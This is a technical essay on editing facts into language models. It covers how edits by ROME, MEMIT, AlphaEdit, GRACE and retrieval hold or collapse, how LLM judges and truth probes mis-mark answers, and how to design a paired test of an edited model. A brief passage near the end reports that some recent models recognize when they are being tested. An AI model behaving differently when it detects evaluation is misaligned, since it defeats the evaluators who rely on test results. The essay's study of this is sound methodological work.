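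How much each change lowers the score depends on the order in which the changes are made. Without instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by less than 4 points each, but letting the model finish its answer lowered them much more. FT-M fell from 100% to 20.2%.

Adding instructions alone lowered GRACE's score by 59 points, probably because the longer prompt produces activations that no longer match the ones in its codebook. The need for matching activations may also explain why GRACE came first in HalluEditBench, whose main test repeats the edited question.

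Edited models often write strange text after the target. One, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A reader would still learn the right name, so part of the drop comes from bad writing rather than a failed correction. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the target, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". This answer is wrong, but the usual test would have marked it correct.

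### Counting gains and losses

Correcting 60% of the chosen errors sounds useful, but the effect on overall accuracy also depends on the answers that were right before. Suppose a model answers 70,000 of 100,000 questions correctly. Its developers edit 1,000 of its errors, and 60% of the edits hold. If the edits also break 1% of the correct answers, the change is

$$0.60 \times 1{,}000 - 0.01 \times 70{,}000 = 600 - 700 = -100$$

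Accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.9%, although most of the edits worked. There were 70 correct answers for every error the developers tried to fix, so damage to even a small share of the correct answers can cancel out the fixes. To keep accuracy from falling, the edits can damage at most 600 of the 70,000 correct answers, or 0.86%.

This leaves out the other 29,000 errors, some of which the edits might correct by accident. Accidental corrections are probably rarer than accidental damage, since a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one.

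The calculation also treats every question as equally common. Suppose instead that users ask each edited question $f$ times as often as each of the others. The gain becomes $600f$ and the loss stays at 700:

| How often users ask each edited question | Gain | Loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as often as the others | 60 | 700 | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Equally often | 600 | 700 | 70.0% | 69.9% |
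| Ten times as often | 6,000 | 700 | 64.2% | 69.1% |

The edits do more good than harm once users ask the edited questions about 1.2 times as often as the others. But users may also often ask the questions that the edits broke. An edit changes the output most for keys similar to the edited one, so correcting a fact about a famous person puts other facts about that person at risk. If users also asked the broken questions ten times as often, the loss would be 7,000 and the edits would again do more harm than good.

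Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, found that five open models were less accurate on obscure facts, meaning those whose subjects and objects appear rarely in training text. Someone who works through a list of a model's errors may therefore correct many facts that few people ask about. By contrast, a single correction to name a new head of government affects a great many questions.

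### When edits accumulate

The 1% assumed in the example is optimistic for a long series of edits to the weights. *The Mirage of Model Editing* also corrected 1,000 QAEdit errors one after another in the same model. With realistic scoring, an average of only 9.3% of the edits still worked at the end, or about 3% excluding FT-M. For ROME and MEMIT, at most 0.2% still worked on any of the three models.

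FT-M kept between 23% and 53% of its edits, but at most 20% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, and on Llama 3 8B 0.4% did. GRACE changed none of the unrelated answers, but it kept at most 2.2% of its edits.

MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Neither reached 30% on Llama 3 8B with any batch size. A single batch is also unrealistic for a developer who has to correct new errors every week.

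Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, followed the decline in more detail. They edited Llama 3.1 8B with zsRE facts, let it answer freely, and had a larger model judge whether the answers matched the targets. In a check of 250 cases, this judge agreed with people 96% of the time. The edits held this often:

| Edits made | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | MEND |
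|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 79% | 80% | 18% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% | 73% | 0% |
| 50 | 83% | 75% | 2% | 0% |
| 200 | 84% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 80% | 71% | 2% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MEMIT's collapse is abrupt. A test with 500 edits would have given no warning of it.

To measure how much editing damages general ability, Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, and tested it on five sets of maths problems. The unedited model averaged 53.5%. After 10 edits with ROME it averaged 50.7%, and after 100 it solved none of the problems. With MEND, 10 edits reduced the score to zero. But after 100 edits with AlphaEdit the model still averaged 53.1%, so the paper's conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities is too strong.

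However, AlphaEdit lowered the same reasoning model's accuracy on unrelated factual questions from 15.5% to 8.0% in the sequential zsRE test. A maths test can therefore miss damage to factual knowledge, perhaps because solving maths problems depends less on recalling facts about particular people and places.

Edits can also affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Locate-then-edit methods make the target highly probable whether or not it is true, and Holmov and colleagues found GPT-2 XL far more confident in facts edited with ROME than in its original ones. If 5% of the entries in a list of corrections are wrong, the edited model will be about as confident in those as in the rest, so users won't be able to use its confidence to spot the errors. The high confidence suggests a calibration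 problem, but measuring it would require comparing confidence with accuracy over many answers, both edited and unedited.

### The argument from fragile directions

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why a small change to one matrix can do so much harm. If an edit adds $\Delta W$ to a matrix whose input is $x$, the layer's output changes by approximately

$$\Delta h \approx J\,\Delta W\,x$$

where $J$ holds the slopes of any nonlinear function that follows the matrix. The theory compares this change with how much the unedited model's activations normally vary.

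Collect the activations for $n$ inputs, subtract their average, and find the principal directions $u_k$, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures that variation, and the typical size of an activation along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If the edit moves an activation by $c_k$ along $u_k$, the relative change is

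$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, and an edit moves an activation by 0.1 along both. That is 1% of the typical variation in the first direction and ten times the typical variation in the second. Language models have many weak directions like the second one. At layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. If successive edits move activations the same way along a weak direction, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. According to the theory, these distortions pass to later layers and eventually disrupt the model's other knowledge.

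The mathematics is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definition of $R_k$, since dividing by a small number gives a large one. Even a huge relative change in the weak directions is harmless if later layers don't use them. Ren and colleagues say they don't assume that these directions carry meaning, and they describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

Their own measurements are a reason for doubt, because they show that a large $R_k$ can't be used by itself to distinguish a harmful edit from a harmless one. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in the layers they measured in Llama 3.1 8B, yet a single edit does little visible harm. MEND pushed $R_k$ above 1 in at most 0.34% of directions in the layers it edits, but it ruins the model within ten edits.

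Ren and colleagues also compared the typical $R_k$ with performance as edits accumulated. Its rank correlation with the share of edits that held was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and −0.77 for WISE. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero. These correlations are hard to interpret because distortion and damage both increase with the number of edits, so the two would be correlated even if the weak directions had no effect on the model's answers.

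The directions along which a model's activations vary most seem to be a better indicator of the collapse. Ren and colleagues measured how well the ten strongest of these directions in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B lined up with the original ones, where 1 means close alignment and 0 means none. With ROME, the alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while the share of edits that held fell from 73% to 43% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, the alignment was still 0.96 after the full dataset, and 69% of the edits held. This comparison covers only two methods, but it suggests that a model fails when edits disturb these directions.

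### Retrieval as a rival

Ren and colleagues compared these editors with the retrieval system by He, Song and Sun, which finds stored updates and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. They averaged four scores: accuracy on the edited questions, on rephrasings, on related questions and on unrelated ones. Retrieval had the highest average in every comparison. Three of the researchers on the study had designed the retrieval system, so they had a stake in the result, but Thede and colleagues got similar results with their own retrieval system.

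The comparison includes two models above 8 billion parameters. For zsRE, these shares of the edited questions received the new answer:

| Method | Llama 2 13B, one edit | Llama 2 13B, all edits | Qwen3 14B, one edit | Qwen3 14B, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 57.4% | 0.5% | 68.5% | 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 37.7% | 28.1% | not reported | not reported |
| WISE | 31.4% | 15.1% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
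| GRACE | 47.8% | 47.4% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Retrieval | 70.4% | 68.8% | 49.3% | 85.4% |

The larger models were no better protected against a long series of edits. ROME beat retrieval for single edits on Qwen3 14B, so retrieval's advantage there is in the average of the four scores, not in every score. Oddly, retrieval did much better on this model with the full store than with a single entry, though a larger store should make the search harder. GRACE kept its edits in both models, but after all the edits the models gave the new answer to fewer than 4% of rephrased questions.

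Retrieval had a larger lead when the update was an event with several consequences, such as the founding of a company with a named chief executive. Ren and colleagues split each event into fact triples for the weight-editing methods and gave the retrieval system the original text. After all the edits, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.0% of questions about the events correctly with retrieval and 14.2% with AlphaEdit. On questions that the events should not affect, the unedited model scored 56.7%, retrieval 50.9% and AlphaEdit 20.0%.

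Retrieval can also break correct answers, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. In a test using invented changes to popular Wikidata entries, it lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 29.7% to 11.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 31.9% to 22.2% for Mistral 7B. The system presumably added irrelevant updates to some prompts, and the models followed them. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 2 points, so it may have been better at ignoring such updates.

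### Half a million real updates

Thede and colleagues created WikiBigEdit, the largest of these tests, by comparing snapshots of Wikidata taken between February and July 2024. It contains 506,035 questions in eight batches. The five models they tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, got an average of 82% of the questions wrong before any update. Updates for the other 18% could not improve accuracy, because the models already answered those questions correctly. Many entries are old facts only recently added to Wikidata, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor, so the benchmark covers gaps in a model's knowledge as well as recent changes in the world.

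On Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had returned to the level of the unedited model. Retrieval answered the updated questions almost perfectly across all eight batches, but its store contained the exact test questions. It scored 78.6% on rephrased questions and 66.2% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Its accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches declined as the store grew, because more irrelevant entries competed with the right one.

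Retrieval barely helped with questions that combine two updates. For example, the question of which company makes the podcast's namesake depends on the facts that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the second fact. The system found both facts for only about 10% of these questions. Even when it did, the models answered hardly any better than with only the first fact, so better search alone would not solve the problem.

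Ordinary finetuning was the best way to change the weights. Thede and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter on each batch in turn, which worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates. Accuracy then declined, eventually to or below its original level, especially on unrelated questions and questions that combine facts. When they blended each new adapter into the previous one with a weight of 0.25, the model learned less at first but forgot very little. Training on later batches sometimes improved its answers to questions from earlier ones. The blended version overtook plain finetuning after about 100,000 updates.

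All this evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest have 8 billion parameters in the two benchmarks of real mistakes and in WikiBigEdit, and 14 billion in the work of Ren and colleagues. Luo and colleagues edited models with up to 123 billion, but many of their scores were too close to chance to reveal much. A larger model might have more room to store new facts without disturbing old ones. It also already answers more questions correctly, so the same rate of damage would spoil more correct answers, and there are fewer errors to fix.

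### The case for changing the weights anyway

Newer methods remain reliable over longer series of edits than ROME and MEMIT. UltraEdit's designers report stable results over many edits. But in tests by Gu and colleagues, a model edited with UltraEdit often gave the new answer only when it answered freely. When choosing between the new answer and the old one, it picked the new one little more often than the unedited model did.

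EtCon, which finetunes the model and then trains it to use the new facts, has a stronger result. After 1,000 zsRE edits, Qwen2.5 7B had gained 65.0 points on the edited questions and lost 4.1 points on unrelated ones. If true corrections held equally well, EtCon would come out ahead as long as users asked fewer than about 16 other questions for every question about an edited fact:

$$\frac{65.0}{4.1} \approx 15.9$$

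The same calculation gives about 11 for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 8B, using Ren and colleagues' results after all the zsRE edits. A general chatbot answers questions on so many topics that its real ratio is probably far higher than either number, unless the edits concern the most popular questions of the day. The ratio for a model that only answers questions about one company's products might stay below both numbers.

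Weight edits also have advantages that accuracy scores don't capture. They don't make a model slower to answer, whereas retrieval made answering take up to twice as long by the end of WikiBigEdit. For a fact that comes up millions of times a day, one slow edit could take less computation than a search for every question. Someone who downloads a model's weights can also leave out a retrieval system's store of updates, so a developer who wants the model to have wrong instructions for making a poison has to put them in the weights. The developer is then deliberately making the model less accurate, and the relevant side effect is how many other answers the edit makes wrong.

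## What would it take to verify that an edited model is more accurate?

Counting the answers that an edit fixes or breaks requires a reference list of correct answers, and that list can contain errors. Suppose the list is wrong on 5% of 10,000 questions, a model answers 90% correctly, and the model's errors are independent of the list's. The model and the list then disagree on at most 1,450 questions, and the model is right on 450 of them. Editing the model to match the list would make those 450 correct answers wrong, and a test based on the same list would count each change as a correction. These answers make up nearly a third of the disagreements. For a model that answers only 70% correctly, the share is about a tenth, so errors in the list matter more as models improve.

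The mistakes most worth fixing are often the hardest to label. For example, many people may ask whether a new treatment is safe before experts agree on the answer. Few people want to know the name of an obscure poet's teacher, even though it is easier to look up.

Checking each disagreement against a second source helps if the two sources are independent. Two websites that copied the same encyclopedia are not independent, and collecting more labels from the same source only repeats its errors. Recording the date for which an answer holds also helps, because an answer that was right last year may now be wrong.

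### Can a language model mark the answers?

Because human marking is slow, many editing studies use another language model as the judge. This can work well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four leading models and ranked the models in the same order. It scored all four higher than the annotators did, by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

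The same approach worked poorly in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14.

A judge can also have a high agreement rate without detecting any errors. The judge in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but it marked every response as faithful and so missed all three inaccuracies. This is a serious weakness for testing edits, because an edit may damage only one answer in a hundred.

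A judge's errors don't always spoil a comparison between a model before and after an edit. Let $b$ be the true share of right answers, $p$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $q$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judged score is

$$s = pb + (1-q)(1-b)$$

If $p$ and $q$ stay the same after the edit, the change in the score is

$$\Delta s = (p + q - 1)\,\Delta b$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.85$, a real gain of 1 point appears as 0.8 points, so the judge understates the gain but gets its direction right. The judged score can mislead if the edit changes the judge's error rates. For example, if accuracy stays at 70% but the model's wrong answers become more convincing and $q$ falls to 0.80, the judged score rises from 71.0% to 72.5%.

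Corrections are especially likely to cause such a change, because the judge may not know the new fact. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a reference answer for each question and told them to grade other answers against it. When the researchers replaced the references with random false ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference. With plausible false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger for random references and smaller for plausible ones.

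GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the random test, so the problem is much smaller with some newer judges. It was also milder for facts that change quickly, so tests of recent updates may be less affected. Benchmarks with deliberately false targets, such as CounterFact, are more exposed to the problem.

A judge may also share the mistake that an edit is meant to correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past stock-market prices. Each model was more than 90% accurate, but they both got a question wrong at over twice the rate expected by chance.

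A judge that shares the unedited model's false belief would accept the old answer and reject the true one, so it would count the correction as an error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. For questions with two possible answers, if all the tested models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, the judge ranks the models in the reverse order of their true accuracy.

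Adding more judges doesn't remove errors they share (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made mistakes in the same places, and that paying for a vendor's better model did not solve this.

Having people mark a random subset is more useful, because it reveals the judge's bias. Suppose a judge accepts 76% of 10,000 answers. On 500 others that people also mark, the judge accepts 77% and the people accept 72%. Subtracting the 5-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 71%. The edited and unedited models need separate corrections, since the judge may be biased differently towards each.

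However, Dorner and colleagues show that using the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed if its agreement with the truth is no higher than the tested model's own score. In that case, 1,000 human labels plus any number of the judge's marks give an estimate no more precise than 2,000 human labels would.

A judge can also look up evidence or decline to mark an answer when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports that this controls the error rate on factual questions. People need to mark the answers the judge declines, because leaving them out can distort the comparison.

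Refusals by the tested model cause a similar problem. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about events after the training data ended, the unedited model refused to answer half the time and the finetuned model a fifth of the time. They scored only the answers given, so the two scores covered different sets of questions. It is safer for an accuracy test to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

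### Do truth probes transfer to new subjects?

A probe that could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true might replace the judge. But people have to label the statements used to train the probe, so it needs a reference too. The standard probe that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts was trained on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. Such a probe is useful for new facts only if it generalizes to them.

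A probe trained to detect truthfulness in one subject also works in some others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but the probes did barely better than chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, but this approach requires labelled examples of each kind.

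How well a probe works also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes ranked almost all true negated statements below false ones. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well but were less reliable for statements that took several steps to check.

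Those tests mostly use statements supplied to the model. To find errors in a model's own answers, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to tell whether the added word was right. They balanced the examples so that the probe could not rely on an answer's length or style. They trained nonlinear probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

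The probes ranked a right answer above a wrong one 68% to 74% of the time on one new dataset and 57% to 68% on the other, where chance is 50%. They beat ordinary right-or-wrong probes in five of six comparisons, so the balancing probably helped, although the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens. Even in the best result, the probes misordered about a quarter of pairs, so they are too inaccurate to detect a one-point change in a model's accuracy. None of these transfer tests used edited models, whose activations may differ from those the probes were trained on.

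### What a random sample can miss

Nobody can list all the consequences of a changed fact as a program can list the legal moves in Othello, so testers have to choose a sample. If an edit breaks a share $f$ of the answers, the chance of finding no broken ones in 300 random checks is $(1-f)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

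Even with a perfect score on 300 checks, the edits could therefore have broken almost 1% of the model's correct answers, or up to about 700 of 70,000. In the earlier example with 1,000 edits, that would be enough to cancel out 600 successful corrections.

To bring the limit below the break-even point of 0.86% in that example, a tester would need about 350 checks without a failure. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000. An edit that broke only 0.5% of the answers would do more good than harm, but it would pass the 350-check test only 17% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few failures would reject fewer such edits.

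These limits apply only to the set of questions that was sampled. If an edit about one person breaks 100 answers out of 100,000, all about that person's family and colleagues, a random sample of 300 questions has about a 74% chance of missing all of them. Testers therefore need to sample closely related facts separately. Rewording the same few questions makes the sample larger without covering more facts. No sample size resolves disagreements among annotators about what should follow from a fact.

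### The same answers from different networks

Networks that give the same answers can still respond differently to a later edit. Suppose a network multiplies its input $x$ by two weights. The output is $6x$ whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 6 and 1. If an edit then adds 1 to the first weight, the output becomes $9x$ in the first case and $7x$ in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies larger linear networks, where the weights and internal representations can change continuously while the output stays the same. Networks with the same output also differ in how sensitive they are to noise.

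*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a visual example with small networks that draw a skull. One network represents the skull symmetrically inside, so changes to its weights can alter both sides together. A conventionally trained network usually represents the two sides through separate but entangled pathways, and this difference can't be seen from the pictures alone.

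Tests that intervene on a network's activations can rule out some explanations of how it works, but more than one may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and searched the possible explanations of how they worked. For a network that reports whether exactly one of two inputs is on, two different algorithms passed every test that swapped internal values. Each algorithm could also be matched to several different sets of neurons.

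Differences that the test questions miss matter more for claims about what a model holds true than for claims about its accuracy, which depend only on its answers. They affect accuracy when people ask new kinds of question or edit the model again. Editing the model again, training it further or making small changes to its activations can reveal differences that more questions of the same kind would miss. Questions from ordinary conversations can also reveal them, because some recent models recognize when someone is testing them. Davidson and colleagues saw signs of this recognition in their own experiments.

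### When a test becomes a target

A score is weaker evidence once someone has used it to choose or train the edit. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of an editing method that all give a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on its own random sample of 300 questions. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the best of the 20 will typically be near 75%. If the researcher reports that score, the method will appear about 5 points more accurate than it is.

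Training directly on the measure is riskier still, as with the reward for not mentioning the prompt.

Testers can prevent the selection effect by holding back a set of questions until the method is final, then using those questions only once. New questions from the same generator keep the model from relying on memorized answers, but they don't reveal whether it has learned patterns specific to that generator. A test in a different format, written by people who had no part in the edit, is better at revealing this.

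### A design for testing an edit

A convincing test begins before the edit. The testers sample questions that people actually ask, establish the correct answers from independent sources, and record the model's answers. They then choose which errors to correct and give the editor the new facts but none of the test questions.

Three comparisons help them interpret the results:

| Comparison | What it reveals |
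|---|---|
| The unedited model, asked again | How many answers change without an edit |
| A retrieval system with the same corrections | Whether changing the weights was worthwhile |
| The same editing method, used to install an undisputed truth | Whether the method and the test work when the reference is not in doubt |

Verification requires asking the unedited model the same questions again, because its answers can vary. If it answers a question correctly on 60% of tries, the question has a 40% chance of being listed as an error. If it is listed, it has a 60% chance of appearing fixed on the next try without any edit.

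The undisputed truth might be the winner of a recent election. If the edited model can't use even that fact, its failure on harder corrections is little evidence of whether the reference answers for those corrections were right.

The questions should cover more than the edited sentence. For the correction from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki as OpenAI's chief scientist, they could include:

| Type | Question | Right answer |
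|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | Who is OpenAI's chief scientist? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Old answer | Is Ilya Sutskever OpenAI's chief scientist? | No |
| Negated | True or false: Jakub Pachocki is not OpenAI's chief scientist. | False |
| Reversed | What post does Jakub Pachocki hold? | Chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Held-out consequence | Who was chief scientist before Jakub Pachocki? | Ilya Sutskever |
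| Related fact | Who is OpenAI's chief executive? | Sam Altman |
| Random unrelated fact | Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene? | John Russell Hind |

Asking about the old answer shows whether the model accepts both names. The unedited model should also be tested on the negated questions, since models often fail on negation without any edit. Reversed questions are fair only when the reversed relation also has a single answer. People who haven't seen the editor's training text should write the consequences, and the test should include only those they agree on.

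Each system should answer in its own words and decide when to stop. Graders should see each answer in full without knowing which system wrote it.

### Counting fixed and broken answers

Both models answer the same questions, so the informative answers are those that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Suppose a random sample of 2,000 questions gives these results:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
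|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 1,360 | 40 |
| Wrong before the edit | 60 | 540 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 71%. McNemar's test, a standard method for such pairs, asks how likely a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would be if fixing and breaking were equally common:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0, \qquad p \approx 0.046$$

This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. An exact calculation, which avoids the formula's approximation, gives 0.057, so the result is borderline. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from almost zero to about 2 points. Pairing still helps a great deal, because treating the two scores as separate samples would have given a $p$ of about 0.5 for the same 1-point gain.

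The test assumes that the questions are independent. If the 60 and 40 came from 15 fixed facts and 10 broken ones, each asked in four wordings that always changed together, the statistic would be $5^2/25 = 1.0$ and $p$ would be 0.32. Testers should therefore count each fact once.

The testers also need enough questions about the edited facts. If only 1% of the questions people ask concern those facts, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 such questions. The testers could sample questions about edited and unedited facts separately, then weight each group's results by how often people ask those questions. McNemar's formula doesn't apply directly to the weighted total, but they can estimate the total's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the facts within each group.

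A clear gain on the random sample would show that the edited model answers more of these users' questions correctly than the unedited one. Good results on negated questions, reversed questions and held-out consequences would make it less likely that the edit had only taught the model to associate a name with a word. These results would not show that the model holds the new fact as it holds its other knowledge, or that the edit caused no rare damage. They also would not show that editing is better than retrieval if retrieval improved accuracy more. They would apply only to this model after these edits, since a longer series of edits can end in a sudden collapse, as happened with MEMIT.
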